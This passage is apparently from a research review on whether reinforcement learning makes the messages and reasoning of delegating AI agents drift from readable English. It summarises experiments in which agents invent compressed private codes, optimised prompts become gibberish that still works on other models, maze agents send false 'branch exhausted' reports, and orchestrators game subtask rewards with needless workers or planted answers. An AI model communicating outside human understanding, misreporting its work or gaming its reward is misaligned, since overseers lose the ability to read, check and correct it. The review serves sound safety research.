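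The third theorem, which matters most for the optimist, is that any limit on drift can be loosened enough to allow a higher reward. The policy with the highest possible reward always gives the right answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so this policy assigns zero probability to some texts that people write, which makes its drift infinite. Mixing a little of it into the best policy within any given limit raises the reward, so the mixture must lie outside that limit.

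The proof doesn't require strange language. For example, if people solve a problem 90% of the time, a model could write the same correct solutions as people, in the same proportions, but make fewer mistakes.

| Model's accuracy | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in nats | 0 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.60 | infinite |

*Drift of a model that writes only human solutions, when people are right 90% of the time.*

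A person might have written any sentence here. The drift becomes infinite only because the model stops making human mistakes, and until then the extra reward requires little drift.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in this theorem can be entirely in the answers, but argue that this is still language drift. When people mostly get a problem wrong, their reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so a model that kept this reasoning and attached right answers to it would be using the reasoning to mean something else. That is true, but the model could instead write correct reasoning that people rarely produce and can still follow, such as a new proof in plain English. The definition counts this as drift too.

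The definition also misses some unreadable text. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because drift depends only on how probable human text remains under the model. A model whose text is always readable can therefore have far more drift than this one.

The usual KL penalty puts the trained model first, and in that order the trade-off disappears once the limit is loose enough. In the earlier pass-or-fail example, a model that always succeeds on a task the reference model solves 1% of the time diverges from it by 4.6 nats, so any looser limit still allows full reward. The third theorem therefore does not show that reasoning text must become unreadable, or that the usual KL limit must lower the highest possible reward.

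Sullivan and Koller report no experiment on this theorem. They cite DeepSeek's language penalty as a result that fits it, but this is one case, and it involves language mixing, which they hesitate to call drift.

### Three small models on school maths

Their experiments test whether reinforcement learning makes text harder to read in practice. They trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written solutions. They trained each model separately by reinforcement learning on the final answer, with no KL penalty, and by imitation of the written solutions, using five random seeds for each method.

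Before reinforcement learning, the models differed in how many questions they could solve, and none had learned to stop after answering. They went on to invent and answer new questions, and the reward depended on the last answer in the text. Qwen2.5-1.5B already got 61% of the questions right, counting its first answers as well, and about two-thirds of its improvement under reinforcement learning came from learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller call this sharpening, which means drawing out behaviour the starting model already has. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B solved very few questions by either count and had to learn something new.

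They measured legibility with a test based partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). They cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three other small models guess the final answer from the part before the cut, without seeing the question. A guess counted as correct if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the reasoning, even when that answer was wrong.

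| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved before training, counting first and last answers | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Solved after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Solved after imitating solutions | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, other models as readers | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility gap, sibling runs as readers | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

*Results in Sullivan and Koller. The gaps compare versions of similar accuracy and add up the difference in correct guesses along the text. A negative gap means that the text from reinforcement learning was harder to read.*

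Reinforcement learning produced less legible text than imitation did for Llama and Gemma, but there was no difference for Qwen. In the last row, the readers had the same training as the writer but a different random seed. Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning understood one another's text less well than imitation-trained runs did, so each run's language seems to have changed in its own way. If that holds for larger models, a worker from a separate training run may understand an orchestrator less well, even when both started from the same model.

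The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Sullivan and Koller compared two kinds of training but did not measure how legible the models were before either. Imitating clear solutions may have improved the text, which alone would create a gap. The test also favours writing that gets to the answer early. Asked what John pays for two pairs of shoes for each of three children at $60 a pair, the imitation-trained Llama wrote two short lines of arithmetic. The version trained with reinforcement learning first restated the question at length. A reader who saw only half of the second solution would know less, although its English is plain.

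Some sentences did lose their meaning. For a problem about a dog groomer who charges $100, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", then correctly worked out the discounted price. In another problem it wrote 2 − 25 = 23 and gave the right answer, 23. A person can still follow both, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models' reasoning never became as illegible as that of some frontier models.

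They also checked that the models used the reasoning they wrote. Replacing a model's reasoning with text of similar length from another question lowered the probability of its original answer by roughly 0.6 in the Llama runs trained by reinforcement learning. The same control would help to interpret the illegible passages in larger models.

### Reinforcement learning that stays near its starting point

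An earlier result seems to conflict with this. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that among the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model, even with no KL penalty.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on maths, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot controller to pick up a can. For each task, they compared reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail reward with supervised training on examples. Because the results depend on the training settings, they trained dozens of versions with different settings. They then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the trained task and forgetting, measured as the fall in scores on unrelated tests.

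Reinforcement learning improved the model's new skill and left its scores on earlier tasks almost unchanged. Supervised training reached similar accuracy on the new task, but the model lost much more of its earlier ability, most of all in maths.

Among the quantities tested, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task with the starting model as the first argument, best predicted forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. With the arguments reversed, it accounted for 93% in the image experiment. Measures of how far the model's parameters had moved were much weaker predictors.

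The image experiment also shows why the methods differ. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Supervised labels might follow an arbitrary rule, such as naming 2 for every even digit, which needlessly changes the network's usual answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers among those the network already gives, so a network that usually named the true digit can continue to do so.

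To confirm that closeness to the original model was what mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised learning to train a network on the correct labels that required the smallest change. It forgot even less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. A separate comparison of four training methods on science questions ruled out the explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it also learns from failures. A method that learned only from the model's own successes also stayed close to the original, while one that learned from other models' successes and failures did not.

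They also prove that, under certain conditions, training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest divergence from the starting policy. One condition is that the model can represent any mixture of two policies it can represent. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this, and training can end far from that policy, as it did when Dymetman's tiny model ended up repeating a single sequence.

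### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The studies disagree partly because they measure distance from different things. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it from the starting model, and Sullivan and Koller measure it from human language. A model that imitates written solutions can move far from its starting point while moving towards ordinary human writing, so both studies could be right about supervised training.

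The unrelated tests in *RL's Razor* cover general knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions, whereas Sullivan and Koller looked at how the model words its reasoning on the task it trained on. Good scores on the *RL's Razor* tests suggest that a trained worker would still understand ordinary requests, but they would not reveal a change in that wording.

Sullivan and Koller propose a more useful reconciliation, in which drift depends on whether the starting model can already do the task. If it can, reinforcement learning only has to make its successes more common, but otherwise training has to build new behaviour, which may bring new wording.

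This may happen because too few attempts succeed. Sullivan and Koller trained on groups of at least 64 attempts at each question. A model that succeeds 2% of the time produces one or two successes in 64 attempts, while one that succeeds 20% of the time produces about 13. If the only successful attempt happens to contain an odd phrase, training strengthens the phrase along with the arithmetic. Among 13 successes, odd phrases mostly cancel out, because they are about as common in the failures. The altered model then generates the next round of attempts, so an accidental change can grow, and a different random seed will lead to different changes. This conjecture would explain why the Llama and Gemma runs became hard for their siblings to read.

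The evidence for the distinction is also thin because the familiar group contained only one model, Qwen, which differs from Llama and Gemma in more than its starting accuracy. A fairer test would train one model both on problems it can partly solve and on problems it cannot solve at all.

Delegation requires dividing work. The models that Sandlund tested rarely divided a document sensibly, so learning to do so through reinforcement learning alone would mean learning a new behaviour, which carries a higher risk of drift. If a developer first teaches the strategy with clearly written demonstrations, the behaviour becomes familiar and less of it has to be learned through reinforcement learning.

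### From private reasoning to messages

*s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, November 2026) reports what happened to messages between model instances during training. In each team, copies of one small model work at the same time without an orchestrator and can message each other at any time.

In one task, each of four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model received a number from 1 to 99, written in words. The team succeeded if any copy submitted all four numbers in order. All four shared the reward, which fell by up to a quarter depending on how many tokens the team had generated. Training for 200 updates with a KL penalty raised the success rate from 1.6% to 93.2%.

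The messages stayed in plain English even though conditions favoured drift. The reward depended on the outcome, writers and readers trained together, and the starting model almost always failed. The average message grew from 56 characters to 74 in the middle of training, when messages often combined a number with a request for the others' numbers, then shrank to 41. Late in training, 90% of messages gave the sender's own number in a sentence like "My private number is forty-two." Training kept the meaning but reduced the variety, with the five most common templates covering 29% of messages at the start and 95% at the end.

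The private reasoning changed far more than the messages did. A typical first stretch of reasoning fell from between 700 and 880 words early in training to 65 by the end. How much a model's reasoning changes is therefore a poor guide to how much its messages will change.

But a private code would have had little benefit in this task. The prompt contained an example message, which influenced the model's output so strongly that "forty-two" made up a quarter of all misstated numbers. A 41-character message is about ten tokens, and cutting each of the four messages to two tokens would raise the reward by only about 0.0002, while a misread message could lose the entire reward.

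In the second task, four copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model searched a branching maze for an exit. Jha and colleagues first trained the model on scripted demonstrations with two message templates, one for claiming a branch and one for reporting that a branch was exhausted. Reinforcement learning left both templates intact. Versions trained without the demonstrations sent free text, which grew shorter but stayed in English.

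The agents kept the demonstrations' wording under reinforcement learning, but some of their reports were false, so a human or model that understood them correctly would still be misled. The demonstrations had taught the agents to write that they had checked every door in a branch. Most of the reports that called a branch exhausted after the agent had seen at most half of it included this phrase, and the exit was in the reported branch 13% of the time. Teams that read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the others. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of teams that read a false report only from 12.0% to 10.0%, a difference about the size of the error.

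A private code can also appear without any training. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of models cooperate in an emergency. One agent could see and treat a sick alien, and the other had the treatment instructions. Each character they sent used up time. In some versions, the agents could also discuss their performance between rounds at any length.

With room for 2,000 characters, pairs of the strongest models wrote in English and succeeded 92% of the time. With 150 characters and the chance to talk between rounds, they invented codes. One pair using GPT-5.4 wrote "@L12gA" to mean a gentle 12-second tone at all six of the alien's faces, starting from the left. On average, messages became more than five times as hard for a model trained on English text to predict. The agents could recombine parts of these codes to express new instructions, but most attempts under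 the tight limit failed. Without the talks between rounds, pairs generally failed and developed little code. Two weaker open models kept to English and never succeeded under the tight limit.

No parameters changed in these experiments, so the KL divergence between each agent and its starting model was zero throughout. A KL penalty therefore cannot stop a model from adopting a code in context.

Fresh workers have no shared history with the model that delegates to them, and shared history is one of the conditions for such codes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested newcomers by replacing one agent after 14 rounds. The new agent saw between zero and ten earlier rounds of the code's use, but not the discussions that had defined it. Teams did better when the newcomer had seen more rounds, but results varied widely between codes. Success rose from 85% for the original pair to 97% with a newcomer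 using one pair's code, but fell from 94% to 55% using another's. Newcomers also asked about unfamiliar symbols with queries such as "P7?", which a worker can do only if the system lets it reply with a question.

In some designs, workers keep their memory from one subtask to the next, and the orchestrator loses reward for every token it sends. The orchestrator and workers then have a reason to shorten their messages and a shared history in which to agree on what the short forms mean.

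## Other ways to hold subtasks to their meaning

A KL penalty discourages unusual wording, regardless of how that wording affects the worker. A developer can also constrain the worker more directly by scoring each worker on the subtask it received, freezing the worker so that it keeps interpreting messages the same way, or making the model in training share its work with a frozen partner.

### Scoring each subtask as written

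Recursive Agent Optimization, the method of Gandhi and colleagues, computes each instance's reward as follows:

reward = s + λ · (average s of the workers it created)

Here s is a score from 0 to 1 for the instance's success at its own task, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. Suppose λ is 0.4 and an instance completes its task (s = 1) using four workers, three of which succeed. Its reward is 1 + 0.4 · 0.75 = 1.3.

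The score for the worker's own task helps to preserve meaning because the scorer doesn't learn. If the subtask is to find a film's release year and the worker returns the director, the worker loses its reward even if the final answer is right. Training therefore pushes the worker towards the scorer's interpretation of the message.

The strongest results come from the crafting game, where a model must make an item whose ingredients may themselves need crafting. With a context of 8,000 tokens, the delegating model succeeded on 95% of tasks and a single agent on 24%. With a much larger context, the two reached 96% and 73%, so much of the gap came from the small context. A separate experiment isolated the effect of scoring subtasks. Workers rewarded only for the orchestrator's result reached 79% after 100 updates, compared with 89% when each had its own score.

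The game is a weak test of language, though, because a subtask is mainly a list of items and quantities, and a program checks whether the worker made them. The meaning of the words therefore can't drift much. For DeepDive's free-text subtasks, the judge was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

Both of those tests set λ to zero because the starting model already delegated often enough to learn from. The bonus matters when a model rarely delegates. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful workers instead of their success rate, the model launched more and more needless workers, and its success rate fell sharply after 40 updates. Under that bonus, with λ at 0.4, an orchestrator that fails its own task but hands out five trivial jobs that succeed would earn 2.0, twice the reward for succeeding alone.

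Using the success rate removes the reward for quantity but still favors easy subtasks. One trivial subtask that always succeeds gets the full bonus of 0.4, while a useful one that succeeds half the time gets 0.2 on average. A judge would also pass many of the planted answers that Cao and colleagues found, because a sub-question that contains its answer is easy to answer correctly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports a related problem, in which agents communicate too much when a judge scores each message.

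### Criteria written before the worker starts

SERA, the method in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (October 2026), replaces the pass-or-fail verdict with criteria that the orchestrator writes for each subtask. The orchestrator gives each criterion a weight and cannot change the list once the worker starts. For the film, it might give a weight of 0.7 to "names a film that tells this legend" and 0.3 to "gives a source for the date". Another instance of the same model then marks the worker's attempt. An incomplete attempt scores zero, while a complete one that fully meets the first criterion and half meets the second scores 0.85.

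The model has to learn to write good criteria, but the obvious signal, the reward for the whole task, is hard to use because the same parameters write the criteria, carry out the subtask and mark it. Suppose the criterion "returns a year" appears in several successful runs. Training on the task reward would make that criterion more common, although it does not distinguish a right year from a wrong one. Workers would then earn full marks for any year, and their scores would rise without their work improving.

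SERA avoids this by training the criteria on comparisons. It copies the environment at the moment of delegation and has several workers attempt the same subtask. A program decides which attempts succeeded, or an outside language model does when no program can check the result. The criteria earn reward for scoring the successes above the failures by a set margin, so lenient criteria gain nothing by raising every score. If the margin is 0.2, the criterion "returns a year" loses 0.2 because it gives a right and a wrong answer the same score, whereas criteria that score them 0.9 and 0.3 lose nothing.

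The comparison needs at least one success and one failure, so SERA skips any subtask whose attempts all succeed or all fail. It therefore never tests the criteria attached to a subtask that every worker can do.

The table compares versions of the method on the crafting game and on a text game in which several agents must coordinate in a shared world. The crafting tests include an extra, harder level, which partly explains why Gandhi and colleagues' method scores lower here than in their own tests.

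| Reward for subtasks | Crafting game | Shared text world |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues: pass or fail | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Criteria from the model, with no training in writing them | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Criteria trained on comparisons | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Trained criteria plus a reward for dividing work | 74.3% | 65.1% |

*Average success in* *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*.

In the shared world, untrained criteria did no better than the judge's simple verdicts, and training the criteria on comparisons added nine points. Rewarding criteria only for spreading scores apart reduced success in the crafting game to 65.8%, because such criteria can separate attempts that are equally bad. The full method made about 36,000 calls to the outside judge, compared with 148,000 for pass-or-fail scoring, but it needs extra attempts at some subtasks. The tests covered only one 4-billion-parameter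 model in two artificial environments.

The last row adds a reward for how the task is divided. If the whole task succeeds, each delegation earns the fraction of the tree's final workers (those that delegate no further) that are in the branch it created. In a tree with eight final workers, a branch with three of them earns 0.375, and a trivial errand for one worker earns 0.125. But an orchestrator that passes its whole question to a single worker, as some of Sandlund's untrained models did, earns the full 1, because that branch contains every final worker.

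*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler way to prevent inflated self-grading. A single agent grades its own attempt from 1 to 5 on a fixed list of skills, and the grades only determine how to split the environment's reward. With a reward of 0.4 and grades of 5 and 2, the shares are 0.32 and 0.08. If the agent gave itself top grades for everything, the total would still be 0.4. The method improved results by 11.5 and 9.8 points on two tasks that mix different skills, and made no clear difference on two others. People wrote the list of skills in advance, so the method does not directly apply to subtasks that an orchestrator invents.

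### A reader that does not learn

The second constraint is to freeze the worker, as the Kimi Team did with Kimi K2.5 to make credit easier to assign. Messages then have to work for a model that training does not change. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to direct several much larger, frozen models. For each step of its plan, it writes a subtask in ordinary language, picks a worker and lists which earlier replies that worker will see.

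A frozen reader rules out a jointly invented code, such as the one in which each verb stood for a year. But people may still not understand the messages, because a frozen model already responds to many strings that mean nothing to them.

*RLPrompt* (2022) used reinforcement learning to find prompts that made a frozen language model perform well on a task. The best prompts were often gibberish, yet many still worked on other models, including larger ones. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested 100 prompts that had been optimised for the open model Vicuna, starting from text by GPT-4. People generally could not understand the results. On every other model tested except Claude 3 Haiku, more than half of these prompts still earned the top rating for producing a response that answered the original prompt. Testing a message on a different model may therefore not reveal that people would misread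 it.

An orchestrator that starts by writing English is less likely to reach such strings. Limiting unusual text also helps. Adding a fluency constraint to RLPrompt made its prompts much more coherent. A KL penalty has a similar effect, so it complements a frozen worker. The strings that get through may also be detectable. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that optimised prompts consist mostly of punctuation and relatively rare nouns, and that a small set of a model's internal activations clearly distinguishes them from ordinary language.

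A frozen worker also cannot improve. If the developer later replaces it with a better model, messages that suited the old worker may not suit the new one. Zenkner and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their system, where the decomposer needs retraining whenever the synthesizer changes.

### Sharing the work with a frozen partner

The third constraint, tandem training, is a compromise in which a frozen model takes part in the work but the trained model still does some of it. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, adapted the idea from chess. They call the model in training the senior and the frozen model, which is usually weaker, the junior. The two write one answer together:

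1. Both models receive the question.
2. At the start of each new word, a coin toss decides which model writes it.
3. Both models see the shared text so far, whoever wrote it.
4. A program checks the final answer.
5. Training updates the senior according to the result and leaves the junior unchanged.

If the senior writes text that the junior cannot continue, the junior will probably get the answer wrong and the attempt will get no reward. Training therefore rewards the senior for writing text the junior can follow, without anyone having to define clear writing.

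West and colleagues first tested this on school maths problems with two small Llama models. The senior had learned from its training data to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets. Tandem training cut the share of its answers with this notation from 99% to zero within 20 updates. In a control run in which the senior trained alone, the share stayed at 99%.

The senior's accuracy fell from 39% to 33% over those 20 updates and later settled at about 30%, still above the junior's 24%. Reinforcement learning without the junior also reduced accuracy, so the junior was probably not the main cause of the drop. A better-tuned version kept accuracy at about 40% and still removed the notation.

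The main experiments trained the senior on every word of a successful answer, including the junior's words, so the notation may have disappeared partly because the senior was imitating the junior. The better-tuned version gave the junior's words only a fifth of the weight, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

In another test, the junior answered in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the senior switched from English to the junior's language within 80 updates. Tandem training pushes the senior toward language the junior understands, so a developer who wants to preserve ordinary English needs a junior that uses it.

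#### A direct comparison with the KL penalty

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the starting model as the junior. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths and updated it only on the words it wrote itself. Because a KL penalty would use the same frozen model as its reference, they could compare the two constraints directly.

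In the table, a problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. For the shared score, the trained model and the frozen one took turns writing one paragraph each. The last column shows how unlikely each token of the trained model's solo reasoning was under the frozen model.

| Training | Solved alone | Solved with frozen partner | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 nats |
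| GRPO with KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 nats |
| GRPO with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 nats |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 nats |

*Results in* Jiao and colleagues.

The weak penalty, typical of recent recipes, made almost no difference. The strong one kept the reasoning closest to the frozen model's predictions but lowered accuracy by about five points. Tandem training kept nearly all of the accuracy, which barely fell when the partner joined in. A plausible reason is that a KL penalty discourages every departure from the starting model, while tandem training discourages mainly those that cause the partner to make mistakes.

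Several limitations weaken this comparison. The scores are uncertain by about two points each, although tests that compared the methods problem by problem did favour tandem training with a partner. Jiao and colleagues tried only two penalty strengths, a hundredfold apart, so a value between them might do better. The tandem-trained model also had fewer updates, 120 against 200. At 120 updates, the model trained with ordinary GRPO was slightly less surprising to the frozen model (0.114 nats) than the tandem-trained model was, but it solved fewer problems.

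#### From shared answers to delegation

Neither tandem study involved delegation, and an analysis by Jiao and colleagues suggests that the benefit may not carry over easily. They separated reasoning steps that make sense on their own from steps that depend on earlier text, such as "So L=3 works." Tandem training made the openings of the dependent steps easier for the frozen model to predict, by about 0.07 nats per token, but made almost no difference to the self-contained steps. The junior always sees the question and everything written so far, but a worker with a fresh context sees only the subtask message, so that message has to be self-contained.

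A version for delegation could send a random share of subtask messages to the frozen starting model and the rest to the worker being trained. The worker could still improve, unlike a permanently frozen one, and the orchestrator would lose reward whenever the frozen model misunderstood a message. A private code would still earn reward on messages sent to the trained worker, so this would reduce the incentive to develop one without removing it.

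The orchestrator might also avoid the frozen model by delegating less. Jiao and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by letting the models swap at every word, and also after 32 tokens without a new word. If swaps were allowed only at the end of a sentence, the senior model could keep control by never ending one. Delegation has no equally simple safeguard, because an orchestrator can do the work itself.

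They also caution that joint success does not prove that the junior understood the senior. The senior may have corrected the junior's mistakes, or the two may have worked partly independently.

### How the constraints compare

| Constraint | What it holds in place | Main cost | Do easy subtasks earn reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Wording | Running a frozen copy of the model, and slower learning of new strategies | Not by themselves |
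| Scoring each subtask (Gandhi and colleagues) | The result the message asks for | A check on every worker | Yes, for the worker and through any bonus |
| Trained criteria (*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*) | The result, as outside checks judge it | Extra attempts at some subtasks | Yes, if workers meet the criteria |
| Frozen worker | The reader | A worker that cannot improve | Not by themselves |
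| Tandem training (Jiao and colleagues) | The reader and, indirectly, the wording | Text generation at about half the speed | Not by themselves |

Tandem training added less time over a whole run than you would expect from the table. It reached its best version after fewer updates, so training took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for ordinary GRPO.

Methods that constrain a subtask's wording or its reader don't use a judge to score individual subtasks, so pointless subtasks get no reward unless they raise the final score. Planting answers in subtasks does raise the final score and can also pass a judge, so preventing it requires a constraint on the orchestrator's own job, such as Role Anchor.
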